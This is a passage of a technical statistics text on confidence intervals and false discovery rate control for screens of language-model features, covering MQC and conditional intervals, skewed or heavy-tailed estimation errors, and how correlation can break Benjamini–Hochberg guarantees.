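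At ψ = 1/2, the MQC interval selects the same features as directional BH at level q, and its near endpoint is further from zero than the symmetric interval's unless the estimate is very large. For an estimate of 2.2, the near endpoint is 0.34 instead of 0.15. The MQC interval also excludes zero for every reported feature. If the errors have a single peak, researchers can therefore replace symmetric intervals with MQC intervals in the ranking procedure without losing any findings.

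Weinstein and Yekutieli compared two higher settings of ψ in a study of type 2 diabetes, using data on 459,653 genetic variants. Using MQC at q = 0.05, they found 35 variants with ψ = 0.7 and 36 with ψ = 0.9. Using BH, they found 27 at level 0.05 and 43 at level 0.10. The choice of ψ mattered more with a different measure of association, for which they found 24 variants using MQC with ψ = 0.7 and 30 with ψ = 0.9, compared with 23 and 31 using BH. A ψ between 0.7 and 0.85 seems a sensible default for a feature screen, though these examples are weak evidence for any particular number.

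*The stable false discovery rate* (2026) uses MQC intervals with ψ = 0.9 to report positive effects. In one illustration, it also computes the intervals at 21 error levels between 0.08 and 0.12 and reports the range that the contributing intervals span. This makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice of level.

### Simulations and the brain study

Weinstein and Yekutieli first simulated a single set of 200 independent features. They drew the sizes of 160 effects from an exponential distribution with mean 0.5 and the other 40 from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, then gave each effect a random sign. (The figure caption says 300 features, but the two groups add up to 200.) With q = 0.2 and ψ = 0.85, the procedure reported 74 MQC intervals. BH reported 55 features at level 0.2 and 77 at level 0.4, so using MQC increased the count by almost as much as doubling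 the BH level did.

The MQC intervals were also mostly shorter than the symmetric intervals for the 55 BH findings, partly because a longer list permits a higher non-coverage level for each interval. Of the 74 intervals, 14 (19%) missed the true effect, compared with 15% of the quasi-conventional intervals for the same features.

A second simulation measured the FCR over 10,000 data sets, each with 300 effects drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 4. With q = 0.05 and ψ = 0.85, the FCR was 0.048 for MQC and 0.018 for the quasi-conventional interval. Both procedures select the same features, so the quasi-conventional intervals were wider than necessary.

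Weinstein and Yekutieli prove that the FCR of the MQC procedure is at least q/2 when the estimates are independent and normal, ψ is below 0.9 and q is below 0.25. The FCR is usually much closer to q. At α = 0.06 and ψ = 0.85, the chance of reporting an interval that misses the true effect is almost exactly 6% for most true effects. It falls to 4.6% for effects near 0.37, and to 3% for effects just above 3.52.

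In the loss-aversion study, MQC intervals with q = 0.1 and ψ = 0.85 determined the sign of 36,131 correlations, compared with 18,844 for directional BH at the same level. Of the 36,131 statements about sign, 27,117 were strict. The brain measurements are correlated, so the theorem does not guarantee the error rate here.

Weinstein and Yekutieli also describe a version of MQC in which the interval includes zero until the estimate, positive or negative, reaches c in size, where c is the cutoff of the symmetric interval. The 27,117 strict statements appear to use this version, in which an interval can exclude zero while its near endpoint is still at zero. At the level used in the study, the interval determined the sign from 2.41 standard errors and excluded zero from 2.60, but its near endpoint did not move away from zero until 2.98.

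The BH findings are the correlations with estimates beyond 2.81. At most 18,844 of the MQC intervals can therefore give a minimum size above zero, while the symmetric intervals give one for every BH finding. MQC nearly doubled the number of directions reported in this study, but it did not increase the number of effects with a known minimum size above zero.

### Shapes for conditional intervals

A conditional interval keeps its coverage among features that passed a cutoff, but it cannot determine the sign of every one. If the researcher reports estimates beyond ±1.96, 5% of features with no effect pass. A 95% conditional interval can exclude zero for at most 5% of those, or 0.25% of all features with no effect. Even if it puts all of that error on one side, it cannot determine the sign of estimates between 1.96 and z(0.0025) = 2.81. If it splits the error equally between the two sides, the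 threshold rises to z(0.00125) = 3.02.

Weinstein, Fithian and Benjamini (2013), in *Selection adjusted confidence intervals with more power to determine the sign*, developed three shapes for conditional intervals. One comes from the shortest acceptance regions, and the other two are conditional versions of the modified Pratt and quasi-conventional intervals, which determine the sign earlier. They recommend the conditional quasi-conventional interval as a good balance between length and early sign determination. This interval extends further towards zero than away from zero. It left 64% of the signs undetermined in the loss-aversion study.

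FCR-adjusted intervals settle more signs than conditional intervals whenever more than 5% of the features pass ±1.96. If exactly 5% pass, each FCR-adjusted interval has level 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the symmetric one needs an estimate of 3.02 to settle the sign, the same as the conditional interval. If 25% pass, it needs only 2.50. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* compares the two methods on 14 genetic variants that an earlier study had linked to sudden cardiac arrest, out of 319,222 tested. FCR-adjusted intervals settled the sign for all 14, and conditional intervals for 9 to 11, depending on their shape. The conditional intervals were shorter, averaging about 0.35 in length, compared with 0.57 for symmetric FCR-adjusted intervals.

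*Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (Dzemski, Okui and Wang, 2025) works out where equal-tailed conditional intervals lie. If the researcher reports only estimates beyond ±1.64, the conditional 95% interval for an estimate barely past the cutoff is 1.77 long, compared with 3.92 for the ordinary interval. The conditional interval lies around zero and does not contain the estimate.

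The problem is worse if the researcher reports only features that raise the output. With a cutoff of 1.64, an estimate of 1.65 gives a 95% conditional interval that contains only negative values. As the estimate approaches the cutoff, both endpoints go to minus infinity. The interval still has correct coverage, but nobody could use it to describe a feature. Dzemski and colleagues advise using these methods only when the estimate is well beyond the cutoff.

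Conditional intervals remain valid for a subset of the reported features only if the choice of subset does not depend on the estimates, as the simulation by Weinstein and Ramdas showed. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* lists validity for any subset as an advantage, but a firmer advantage is that conditional intervals limit the ratio of expected misses to expected reports under any correlation. The R package *selectiveCI* computes both conditional and FCR-adjusted intervals.

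### Favouring one direction

Some screens are run mainly to find effects in one direction. An engineer looking for features that make a model refuse harmful requests wants to know which ones raise the probability of refusal and by how much. For features that lower it, knowing the direction may be enough.

The intervals in *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* exploit the fact that effects just above zero and effects just below zero have separate error allowances. For an effect just below zero, the interval misses if a positive estimate settles the sign, or if the near endpoint of a negative estimate leaves zero. An interval that favours positive effects spends almost all of this allowance on the first case. For effects above zero, it keeps the ordinary equal split. At α = 0.05, with a maximum acceptance region 1.3 times the symmetric length, the cutoffs are:

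| Interval | Settles "positive" from | Positive near endpoint leaves zero from | Settles "zero or negative" from | Negative near endpoint leaves zero from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1.96 | 1.96 | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| Modified Pratt | 1.65 | 3.45 | −1.65 | −3.45 |
| Favouring positive effects | 1.65 | 1.96 | −1.96 | −3.45 |

The interval thus gives positive findings an early sign and an early minimum size by doing worse for negative ones. The paper recommends a multiple of 1.3, which settles positive signs at 1.647. The earliest possible point is 1.645, so a larger multiple would gain almost nothing.

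A simpler way to favour positive effects is to shift the ordinary interval so it always runs from 1.65 below the estimate to 3.45 above it. This gives higher minimum sizes for positive effects. But every interval becomes about 5.1 long instead of 3.9, and we can conclude that an effect is negative only if its estimate is below −3.45.

The intervals are not mirror images, so the researcher again has to rank features by the smallest non-coverage level at which each interval succeeds, not by |Y|. In the ten-feature example, the researcher ranks 1.75 ahead of −1.9 and reports seven features at level 0.07. The intervals for 4.1, 2.6 and 2.2 begin at 2.29, 0.79 and 0.39, and those for 1.75 and 1.50 begin at zero. The interval for −3.2 runs from −5.01 up to and including 0, although −3.2 is the second-strongest estimate. The researcher has to choose the favoured direction in advance.

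### Which shape for which study

The MQC interval is the best choice for most feature screens. The main decision is the value of ψ, which depends on how much the researcher values finding the direction of more features over setting a minimum size for their effects. If the list is a set of candidates to retest on new prompts, a ψ of about 0.85 adds features whose direction is determined but whose effects may be tiny. If engineers will use the list to decide which features to change, a ψ nearer 1/2 is better, because a feature whose effect could be almost zero is of little use to them. With ψ = 1/2, every statement of direction also rules out an effect of exactly zero, which matters for outputs such as sampled text, where such an effect is possible.

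Pratt's interval suits researchers who want to report as many directions as possible and don't need minimum effect sizes. They report the same features with it as with BH at level 2q, and also get an upper limit on each effect. The direction-preferring interval is better than either when one direction matters much more than the other and researchers can say so beforehand.

Conditional intervals remain an option for features chosen by a fixed cutoff, if some directions may stay open.

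None of these shapes limits the chance that at least one interval on the list is wrong. Benjamini, Madar and Stark (2013), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals uniformly more likely to determine signs*, give intervals that are all correct at once with a chosen probability and that determine signs more often than standard simultaneous intervals. They are practical for a handful of features, but in a screen of 10,000 they would leave most directions undetermined.

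## Checking the shape of the estimation error

The p-values and intervals in the previous sections depend on the *estimation error*, Y − θ, which is the amount by which an estimate misses the true effect. The guarantees make different assumptions about it:

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the error in each estimate |
|---|---|
| Weak directional FDR ≤ FCR, for sign-determining intervals | Nothing |
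| BH at level 2q with weak statements | The one-sided p-values are valid |
| FCR adjustment | The marginal interval is valid at every level |
| Ranking procedure for sign-determining intervals | The intervals are also nested and move with the estimate, and the error is symmetric |
| Quasi-conventional and MQC intervals | The error also has a single peak |

Every row except the first also needs independent features. P-values and intervals based on the normal distribution are valid only if the researcher also knows the standard error.

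Symmetry is the easiest of these assumptions to relax. Guo and Romano note that if the distribution of an estimate under no effect is known, a simple transformation makes it symmetric. The single peak matters more for the MQC interval, because it ensures that the upper end of the acceptance region rises with θ. If the error has a second peak in its tail, the upper end can fall over some range of θ, and the formula can omit effects that belong in the interval. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* also assumes a symmetric, single-peaked error, and mentions that other distributions need adjusted intervals.

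These assumptions concern the error in the average, so the distribution of effects on individual prompts can have any number of peaks. In an earlier example, ablation raised the log-probability by 0.30 on 60% of prompts and lowered it by 0.40 on the rest, which gives a distribution with two peaks. But the average over 400 prompts depends only on how many of them show the increase, and this number has a bell-shaped distribution around 240.

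Averages of many independent effects are usually close to normal, but the statistician Harold Hotelling warned at the Fourth Berkeley Symposium that the approximation is typically good in the middle of the distribution and bad in the tails. Significance tests use the tails, and accuracy there matters most in a large screen.

### A feature active on 5 of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a feature is active on 0.5% of prompts, so a sample of 1,000 contains five active prompts on average. Ablating the feature raises the log-probability of the right answer by 1 on a fifth of the active prompts and lowers it by 0.25 on the rest. The true average effect is zero, since 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.25.

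The number of large increases in the sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the number of small decreases follows one with mean 4. The sum of all the effects has variance 1 × 1² + 4 × 0.25² = 1.25 and standard deviation 1.118. If the researcher knows the standard deviation, Y is the sum divided by 1.118.

For Y to exceed 3.89, the sum must exceed 4.35. This can happen in several ways:

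- At most two decreases and at least five increases: 0.238 × 0.00366 = 0.00087.
- Three to six decreases and at least six increases: 0.651 × 0.00059 = 0.00039.
- Seven or more decreases and at least seven increases: about 0.00001.

The total is 0.00127, compared with 0.00005 for a normal distribution. The feature is therefore about 25 times as likely to be called "positive" as it should be.

Usually the researcher has to estimate the standard error from the same 1,000 prompts, and this moves the problem to the other side. The sample contains no large increases 37% of the time. All the active prompts then show the same small decrease, the estimated standard error is far too small, and the feature looks clearly negative. The table gives both results at the cutoffs that symmetric intervals need in a screen of 10,000 features with q = 0.05:

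| Features reported | Cutoff | Normal chance, per side | Chance of "positive", standard error known | Chance of "negative", standard error estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 21% |
| 2,000 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 200 | 3.29 | 0.05% | 0.44% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 3.89 | 0.005% | 0.13% | 0.0007% |
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.00025% | 0.030% | practically zero |

The last column falls quickly because an estimated standard error limits the z-score. If a feature is active on N prompts, its z-score cannot be much larger than √N, whatever its effects are. For a feature active on five of 1,000 prompts, the limit is 2.24. A feature must be active on at least 15 prompts to pass 3.89 and at least 21 to pass 4.56. Rarely active features therefore add many wrong directions to long lists, and short lists leave them out even if their effects are strong.

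### Probabilities, ratios and few seeds

Bounded outputs can produce skewed errors even if a feature is active on every prompt. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Ablating the feature can raise this by at most 0.01 but lower it by up to 0.99. If ablation raises the probability by about 0.004 on 99% of prompts and lowers it by 0.6 on the other 1%, the average effect is about −0.002.

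A sample of 400 prompts has a 1.8% chance of containing none of the prompts with a large decrease. In that case, the average effect is positive and its estimated standard error is very small. If the small increases have a standard deviation of 0.002, the z-score is about 40, with the wrong sign. Among 10,000 features like this one, about 180 would pass any usual cutoff in the wrong direction, and no test or plot of a feature's 400 sampled effects could reveal the error.

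A different problem arises when researchers divide the effect on each prompt by a baseline difference, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers. If this gap is 0.01 on one prompt and ablation changes it by 0.2, the score is 20. That one prompt makes the mean score positive even if 999 others each have a score of −0.01. A negative gap also reverses the sign of the score.

If the effect and the gap are independent and normally distributed around zero, their ratio follows a *Cauchy distribution*. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the average of 1,000 Cauchy values varies as much as a single value. Averaging the ratio over more prompts therefore doesn't make the estimate more precise. If the average gap is clearly different from zero, the researcher should instead divide the average effect by the average gap.

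The standard error is hard to estimate from only a few trained models. With normal data from three models, a feature with no effect has a 4.5% chance of a z-score beyond ±4.56, instead of the 0.0005% expected if the z-score were normally distributed. With two models, the z-score has a Cauchy distribution, and the chance is 13.7%.

Loper and Regier simulated 50,000 effects with two measurements each. For 10% of the effects, the measurements had up to ten times the variance of the rest. When the analysis assumed that all measurements had the same variance, directional BH with a 10% target got up to 43% of its reported signs wrong.

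The researchers also compared two ways of processing the same raw data from experiments on how small molecules change gene expression. Each method came with its own estimate of the measurement error. When these error estimates were assumed to be correct, directional BH reported 138,009 directions for the original method and none for the newer one. Repeat measurements gave the opposite ranking. For the newer method, the researchers found a set of 100,000 estimates in which only 5% of the signs disagreed with the repeat measurements, which suggests that fewer than 10% of the signs were wrong. For the original method, no set gave a useful bound on the share of wrong signs, and disagreements were most common among the largest estimates. A high z-score is therefore weak evidence of a direction if the standard error comes from an untested model.

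### The Cauchy counterexample

Heavy tails can cause a procedure to lose control of directional errors even when the researcher knows the error distribution and uses the right p-values. Holm's procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. It keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below α. Shaffer (1980), in *Control of Directional Errors with Stagewise Multiple Test Procedures*, showed that this guarantee can fail if the researcher also states directions and counts wrong ones as errors. Guo and Romano report that the counterexample uses independent test statistics with Cauchy distributions.

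For example, suppose there are two features, α is 5%, and the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution. The cutoffs are then 25.5 for the first rejection and 12.7 for the second. Feature A has no effect, and feature B has an effect of 36.

- B passes the first cutoff in the right direction 97% of the time, which lowers A's cutoff to 12.7. The procedure therefore rejects A with probability 4.9%.
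- B passes the first cutoff in the wrong direction with probability 0.5%.

With Cauchy estimation errors, the chance of reporting at least one wrong sign is 5.4%, because the chance of a wrong sign shrinks too slowly as the effect grows. If the errors were normal, an effect strong enough to pass selection reliably would almost never be given the wrong sign, so the chance of reporting at least one would stay within 5%.

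*Stepwise Multiple Test Procedures and Control of Directional Errors* (Finner, 1999) extended Shaffer's positive result to a large class of stepwise procedures. One sufficient condition is that the logarithm of the error density is concave, meaning it never curves upwards. The normal distribution satisfies this condition, but the Cauchy distribution does not. The extension also covers normal data when all the test statistics use the same variance estimate.

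The counterexample concerns the probability of making any error, and does not apply to the average error rates that most screens use. Guo and Romano's result for BH at level 2q requires only valid p-values and independence, so it also holds for Cauchy errors if the p-values are computed from the Cauchy distribution.

### Checks before computing intervals

The simplest check is to count the independent active prompts behind each estimate. The common rule of thumb of 30 observations for a normal approximation is far too low for the extreme cutoffs in a large screen. Based on the standard large-sample correction for skewness, the effects in the worked example would need about 1,800 active prompts to bring the chance of a false "negative" at a cutoff of 3.89 within a factor of two of its value under a normal distribution, though less skewed effects would need fewer.

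It also helps to compute the share of the total squared effect that comes from the few prompts with the largest effects. If one prompt contributes half of the total, the estimate is unlikely to be close to normal.

The next check is a resampling plot. The researcher draws 1,000 prompts with replacement from the original sample of 1,000, recomputes the average, repeats this several thousand times, and plots the averages. Separate clumps or a long tail on one side show that the normal approximation is poor. With five active prompts, for example, 0.7% of the resamples contain none of them and give an average of exactly zero. Resampling needs no further runs of the model, but it cannot account for kinds of prompt missing from the sample. A smooth plot also provides little evidence about tail probabilities of 0.005%.

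### Replacing the normal distribution

If effects are normally distributed, replacing the normal cutoff with one from the t-distribution fully accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated standard error, but it does not correct for skewness. The intervals widen, especially with few observations. At a non-coverage level of 0.0001, the normal cutoff is 3.89, while the t cutoff is 3.93 with 400 prompts, 4.90 with 20 template averages, 15.5 with five trained models and 100 with three. A claim about models from different seeds therefore needs either many models or a short list of features fixed in advance.

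The bootstrap-t interval does so approximately. For each resample, the researcher subtracts the original average from the resample's average and divides the difference by the resample's standard error. The percentiles of these values replace the normal cutoffs. At a level of 0.0001, only one resample in 20,000 falls beyond each cutoff, so a stable interval requires at least a million resamples per feature. The method fails when very few prompts are active, because some resamples then contain no active prompts and have a standard error of zero.

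A simpler bootstrap uses the percentiles of the resampled averages. With fewer than ten active prompts, its interval at this level always includes zero, because too many resamples average exactly zero. With either bootstrap, coverage is only approximate, so the bound on the FCR is too.

Sign-flip tests require no assumptions about the size of the tails. If the effects are symmetric around zero, each one was equally likely to have the opposite sign. The researcher flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the sum is at least as far from zero as the original. Inactive prompts add nothing to the sum, so N active prompts give a two-sided p-value of at least 2/2ᴺ. With five active prompts, the minimum is 0.0625, and reaching 0.0001 requires at least 15.

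However, the test assumes symmetric effects, and a zero average does not guarantee symmetry. In the worked example, a sample with 15 decreases and no increases would give a p-value of 0.00006, although the true average is zero. The researcher can test the claim that a feature raises the output on more prompts than it lowers it by counting increases and decreases and using an exact binomial test. This test is valid for effects of any size, but a feature labeled "positive" this way can have a negative average effect.

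None of these methods protects against rare, large effects that are missing from the sample. Without a limit on the size of the effects, no interval for an average can be both valid for every distribution and informative. Changes in a probability do have a limit, since they lie between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval that extends

√(2 ln(2/α)/n)

to each side of the average of n independent prompts. At α = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.14. Establishing the sign of the average effect of −0.002 in the earlier example would take about five million prompts.

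Repeating the measurement does not always solve this problem either. If that example is repeated with only 50 prompts, 61% of the time the repeat contains none of the large decreases and gives the wrong sign. This is more than the 50% that Loper and Regier's bound allows.

### A minimum-activity rule

The researcher can also exclude features with too few active prompts, using a minimum fixed before anyone sees the effects. Otherwise the researcher could choose a minimum that keeps a favourite finding.

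This rule discards features that may matter a great deal, such as one active only on a rare kind of dangerous request. Searching for more prompts that activate these features is often better. Finding 1,800 active prompts for a feature active on 0.5% of text takes about 360,000 prompts, but running the model once on each prompt records the activity of every feature. The researcher then ablates each feature only on its own active prompts. Averaging over only these prompts keeps the sign of the average effect but not its size, so the researcher has to state which prompts the average covers.

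### Intervals when the standard error is estimated

The symmetric t interval works in the ranking procedure if each feature's standard error comes from its own independent data. The researcher then ranks the features by their t-based p-values instead of by |Y|, and the proof of the FCR bound is otherwise the same. If all features share one estimated standard error, the estimates are no longer independent, and this proof does not apply.

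Finding intervals that determine the sign earlier remains an open problem when the standard error is unknown. Weinstein and Yekutieli derive the MQC interval for a known standard error. For the unknown case, they point to Finner (1994), *Two-Sided Tests and One-Sided Confidence Bounds*, which proposes an improvement on the usual t interval. They suggest adapting it to behave like MQC, but warn that it may be hard to show that the adapted interval meets the conditions of their theorem.

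Until someone does this, researchers can put the estimated standard error into the MQC formula when they have several hundred independent active prompts and little skewness. With 400 prompts, the t and normal cutoffs are almost the same. With 20 template averages, the t statistic for a feature with no effect exceeds the normal cutoff of 3.89 about ten times as often as it should. The symmetric t interval is safer in that case, although it determines the sign of fewer effects.

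## What correlation between features does to the error rate

The error bounds for directional BH and for sign-determining intervals assume that the estimates for different features are independent, which is rarely true of estimates from one model. Correlation usually changes the expected share of wrong directions very little, but it makes the share in any single study much harder to predict.

### Where the correlation comes from

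Researchers usually measure every feature on the same prompts. If the sample happens to contain many prompts on which the model's output is easily disrupted, thousands of ablations will look more harmful than they are. In the autoencoder experiments of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), about 10,700 to 31,100 features had a nonzero attribution score on each example, so one unusual prompt can shift many estimates at once.

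Features that fire on the same prompts can have correlated effects. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that some pairs of features occur in the same documents mostly because they fire on the same token or on consecutive ones. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of prompts and fire together on 5%. If ablating each feature changes the output by a fixed amount whenever it fires, their effects across prompts have a correlation of 0.44 when both changes are in the same direction and −0.44 when they are in opposite directions. If the features' true average effects are zero, their effects are correlated only if they also tend to agree, or to disagree, in direction on the prompts they share.

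A third source is overlap between the directions themselves. In a toy model with five true features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained autoencoders whose limit on active features per input was too low. The learned directions then absorbed part of any correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation. According to the paper, negative correlations are common in language. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that frequently active features tend to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. A small step along one direction in such a pair is a small step backwards along the other, so the two steering estimates have a correlation near −1.

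### Measuring it from per-prompt effects

A researcher can estimate the correlation between the errors of two average effects from the stored effects of each feature on each prompt. For independent prompts, it equals the correlation between the two features' effects across prompts. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should correlate the template averages instead.

The most useful single number is the mean squared correlation over all pairs of features, because it determines how much the share of errors varies between studies. With 10,000 features there are about 50 million pairs, but a shortcut avoids computing them one by one:

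1. Arrange the effects in a table X with one row for each of the n prompts and one column for each of the m features. Scale every column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the n-by-n matrix XXᵀ/(n − 1) and add up its squared entries. The total is the same as for the m-by-m correlation matrix.
3. Subtract m for the features' correlations with themselves, and divide by m(m − 1).
4. Subtract 1/(n − 1), the average squared correlation that chance alone produces between unrelated features.

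With 400 prompts, the last step subtracts 0.0025, and the square root of the result is the root-mean-square correlation. Without the subtraction, unrelated features would appear to have a typical correlation of 0.05.

### One shared factor and no true effects

Suppose that no feature has any effect and that every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.3. Each estimate can then be written as

Yᵢ = √0.3 F + √0.7 εᵢ,

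where the factor F is the same for all features, each εᵢ belongs to one feature, and all are independent standard normal variables. F describes the sample of prompts, not the model, and a new sample brings a new value of F.

Each Yᵢ is still standard normal, so each feature has a 5% chance of passing ±1.96. But F is fixed within one study, so the estimates scatter around √0.3 F with a standard deviation of 0.837. If F = 0, a feature passes when εᵢ is beyond ±2.34, which happens for 1.9% of features. If F = 2, the estimates centre on 1.10, and 15% pass.

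| Shared factor F | Features that pass, out of 10,000 | Share of these called "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191 | 50% |
| 1 | 470 | 97% |
| 2 | 1,508 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 3,525 | almost 100% |

The number of features that pass still averages 500 over all values of F, but its standard deviation is about 490, compared with 22 when the estimates are independent. A study with F = 2 would seem to show that the model contains 1,500 features that all push the same way.

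BH protects against much of this, because when there are no true effects it reports nothing in most studies. But when it does report features, it can report many. With F = 2.5 and q = 0.10, it reports about 190 of the 10,000 features, all wrongly and nearly all as "positive".

### The average share and the share in one study

Now give 1,000 of the 10,000 features a true effect of 3 standard errors, half of them positive and half negative, and keep the correlation at 0.3. BH at q = 0.10 then gives the following results:

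| Shared factor F | Features reported | Zero effects among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 637 | 10 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 649 | 42 | 6.5% |
| 2 | 892 | 312 | 35% |
| 3 | 2,925 | 2,345 | 80% |

Negative values of F give the same counts with the signs reversed. The share of reported directions that are wrong averages about 8.3% over all studies, slightly less than the 9% that independent estimates would give. The FDR is therefore controlled, but in about one study in twenty, F is at least 2 in absolute value, and more than a third of the directions reported in those studies are wrong.

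The errors are also concentrated among the positive effects. With F = 2, BH reports 793 positive effects, of which 39% are false, and 99 negative effects, practically all real. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) similarly warns brain researchers that BH on two-tailed tests does not control the error rate separately among positive and negative findings.

Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains why the average barely moves. If π₀ is the share of features with zero effect, the false share in any study is exactly

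qπ₀ × (share of zero effects that pass the cutoff) / (share expected to pass by chance).

In the study with F = 2, the cutoff is 2.615. By chance, 0.89% of zero effects should pass it, but 3.47% do, 3.9 times as many. The false share is therefore 0.09 × 3.9 = 35%. For any cutoff fixed in advance, the ratio of actual to expected passes averages exactly 1, however strong the correlation. Correlation can change the FDR only because BH chooses its cutoff from the same data.

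Usually that choice helps slightly. A factor that lets more zero effects pass also lengthens the list, which loosens the cutoff, and the ratio is smaller at looser cutoffs. For weak correlation, when BH reports a substantial fraction of the features, Sun proves that the mean false share shifts in proportion to the mean squared correlation, while its standard deviation is approximately

qπ₀ × cλ(c) × √(mean squared correlation / 2).

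Here c is the cutoff and λ(c) is the normal density at c divided by the probability of exceeding c. For c = 2.71 and a root-mean-square correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 58% of qπ₀. With q = 0.10 and π₀ = 0.9, the false share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around 9%, while its average typically moves by about a tenth of a point.

Real data show the same pattern. Sun built 1,000 data sets from liver-sample measurements of 10,000 genes, which had a root-mean-square correlation of 0.28, and added known effects to a tenth of the genes. At q = 0.10, the false share averaged 8.0%, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points. It averaged 27% in the fifth of the data sets with the largest false shares and 1.5% in the fifth with the smallest.

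Researchers can estimate the share of false findings in their own study with cashr, a program by Sun and Matthew Stephens that fits the distribution the noise actually took in a data set. Sun used it to estimate the false share in each of the 1,000 data sets. The estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the true shares but were too high on average (11.6% against 8.0%). In a well-known leukaemia data set, an estimated 54% of the 1,579 findings from BH at q = 0.10 are false by this method. The method counts findings whose true effect is zero, not findings with the wrong sign, but it would still be a useful warning for a feature screen.

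### When BH is safe, and why two tails spoil the proof

When the estimates are independent, the FDR of BH is exactly qπ₀. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that it stays at or below this value under positive regression dependence (PRDS). PRDS requires that if a zero-effect feature has a larger p-value, the other p-values are at least as likely to be jointly large. One-sided tests of normal estimates satisfy PRDS if the estimate for each zero-effect feature has a non-negative correlation with every other estimate.

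Ghosh and Sarkar (2026), in *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, use a condition that is weaker than PRDS but still enough to control the false discovery rate. Given strong evidence for other features, the probability that a zero effect's p-value is below u, divided by u, must fall as u grows. PRDS implies this condition.

Two-sided tests can violate PRDS even if all correlations are positive. A two-sided p-value is small when the estimate is far from zero in either direction, and a positively correlated estimate tends to be higher in one case and lower in the other. Suppose feature A has no effect, feature B has an effect of 4 standard errors, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

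- If A's estimate is 0, B's estimate has mean 4 and standard deviation 0.87. It passes a cutoff of 2 with probability 99%.
- If A's estimate is 3, B's has mean 5.5 and practically always passes.
- If A's estimate is −3, B's has mean 2.5 and passes with probability 72%.

Estimates of 3 and −3 are equally likely and give A the same p-value, so B passes 86% of the time at that p-value. Stronger evidence for A has made B less likely to pass, the reverse of what PRDS requires. This is also harmful, because a false finding adds most to the proportion of false findings when there are few true ones.

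Most statisticians believed that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided tests of normal estimates under any correlation. Simulations kept supporting this. In a 2010 review, Benjamini called the evidence "simutheoretical" and convincing, but noted that a full proof was missing.

### The 2026 counterexample

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) proved that the belief was false. GPT-5.6 Pro was given the definition of BH and asked to prove or disprove the conjecture. In about 90 minutes it produced the proof, the example and code for the numerical part, and Dobriban then checked the argument.

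The example has one shared factor Z and three groups of features:

| Group | Share of features | True effect | Contribution of Z to the estimate | Mean estimate if Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero effects | 96% | 0 | +0.3Z | 0.9 |
| Weaker effects | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3Z | 1.5 |
| Stronger effects | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72Z | 2.24 |

A large positive Z moves the zero effects away from zero and all the real effects towards it. At q = 0.01, the FDR is above 0.0104 when there are enough features.

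The proof fixes Z, which makes the estimates independent. With very many features, the share that passes any given cutoff then barely varies, so the proof can bound the BH cutoff and the false share for that Z. It splits the values of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals, finds a lower bound on the false share in each using computer arithmetic with guaranteed rounding, and adds up these bounds, weighted by the probability of each interval.

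Sun traces the excess to the 6% of cases in which Z is at least 1.5. These contribute 0.0038 to the FDR, compared with 0.0006 if the estimates were independent. Values below 1.5 contribute 0.0078, less than the 0.0090 they would contribute under independence. The total FDR is 0.0116 in the limit of infinitely many features but only 0.0102 with 20,000, so the excess would have been easy to miss in a simulation.

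### How large the excess can be

Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, shows that BH can exceed every level q between 0 and 1, for one-sided and two-sided tests. The worst case is at least as bad as these values:

| Chosen level q | FDR reaches at least, two-sided | FDR reaches at least, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
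| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| 0.10 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| 0.20 | 0.231 | 0.280 |

Unlike the two-sided examples, the one-sided examples need negative correlations between zero effects and real ones. Without them, positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS) would guarantee control of the error rate.

For small q, the two-sided bound grows like q√(ln(1/q))/(2√π), and the one-sided bound grows twice as fast. The ratio of the FDR to q therefore has no upper limit, but it rises extremely slowly as q shrinks. By Lei's formula, the two-sided lower bound reaches twice q only when q is around one in ten billion.

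An upper limit came in November 2026. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proves that for two-sided tests with jointly normal errors, any correlations and any number of features,

P(false share ≥ x) ≤ u/x and FDR ≤ u(1 + ln(1/u)), where u = eπ₀q is below 1.

If π₀ is close to one, the bound allows an FDR of up to 63% at q = 0.10 and 12.5% at q = 0.01. To guarantee an FDR of at most 10%, the researcher would have to run BH at about q = 0.0075. This is stricter than the harmonic correction for 10,000 features, so the bound is useful mainly for much larger screens.

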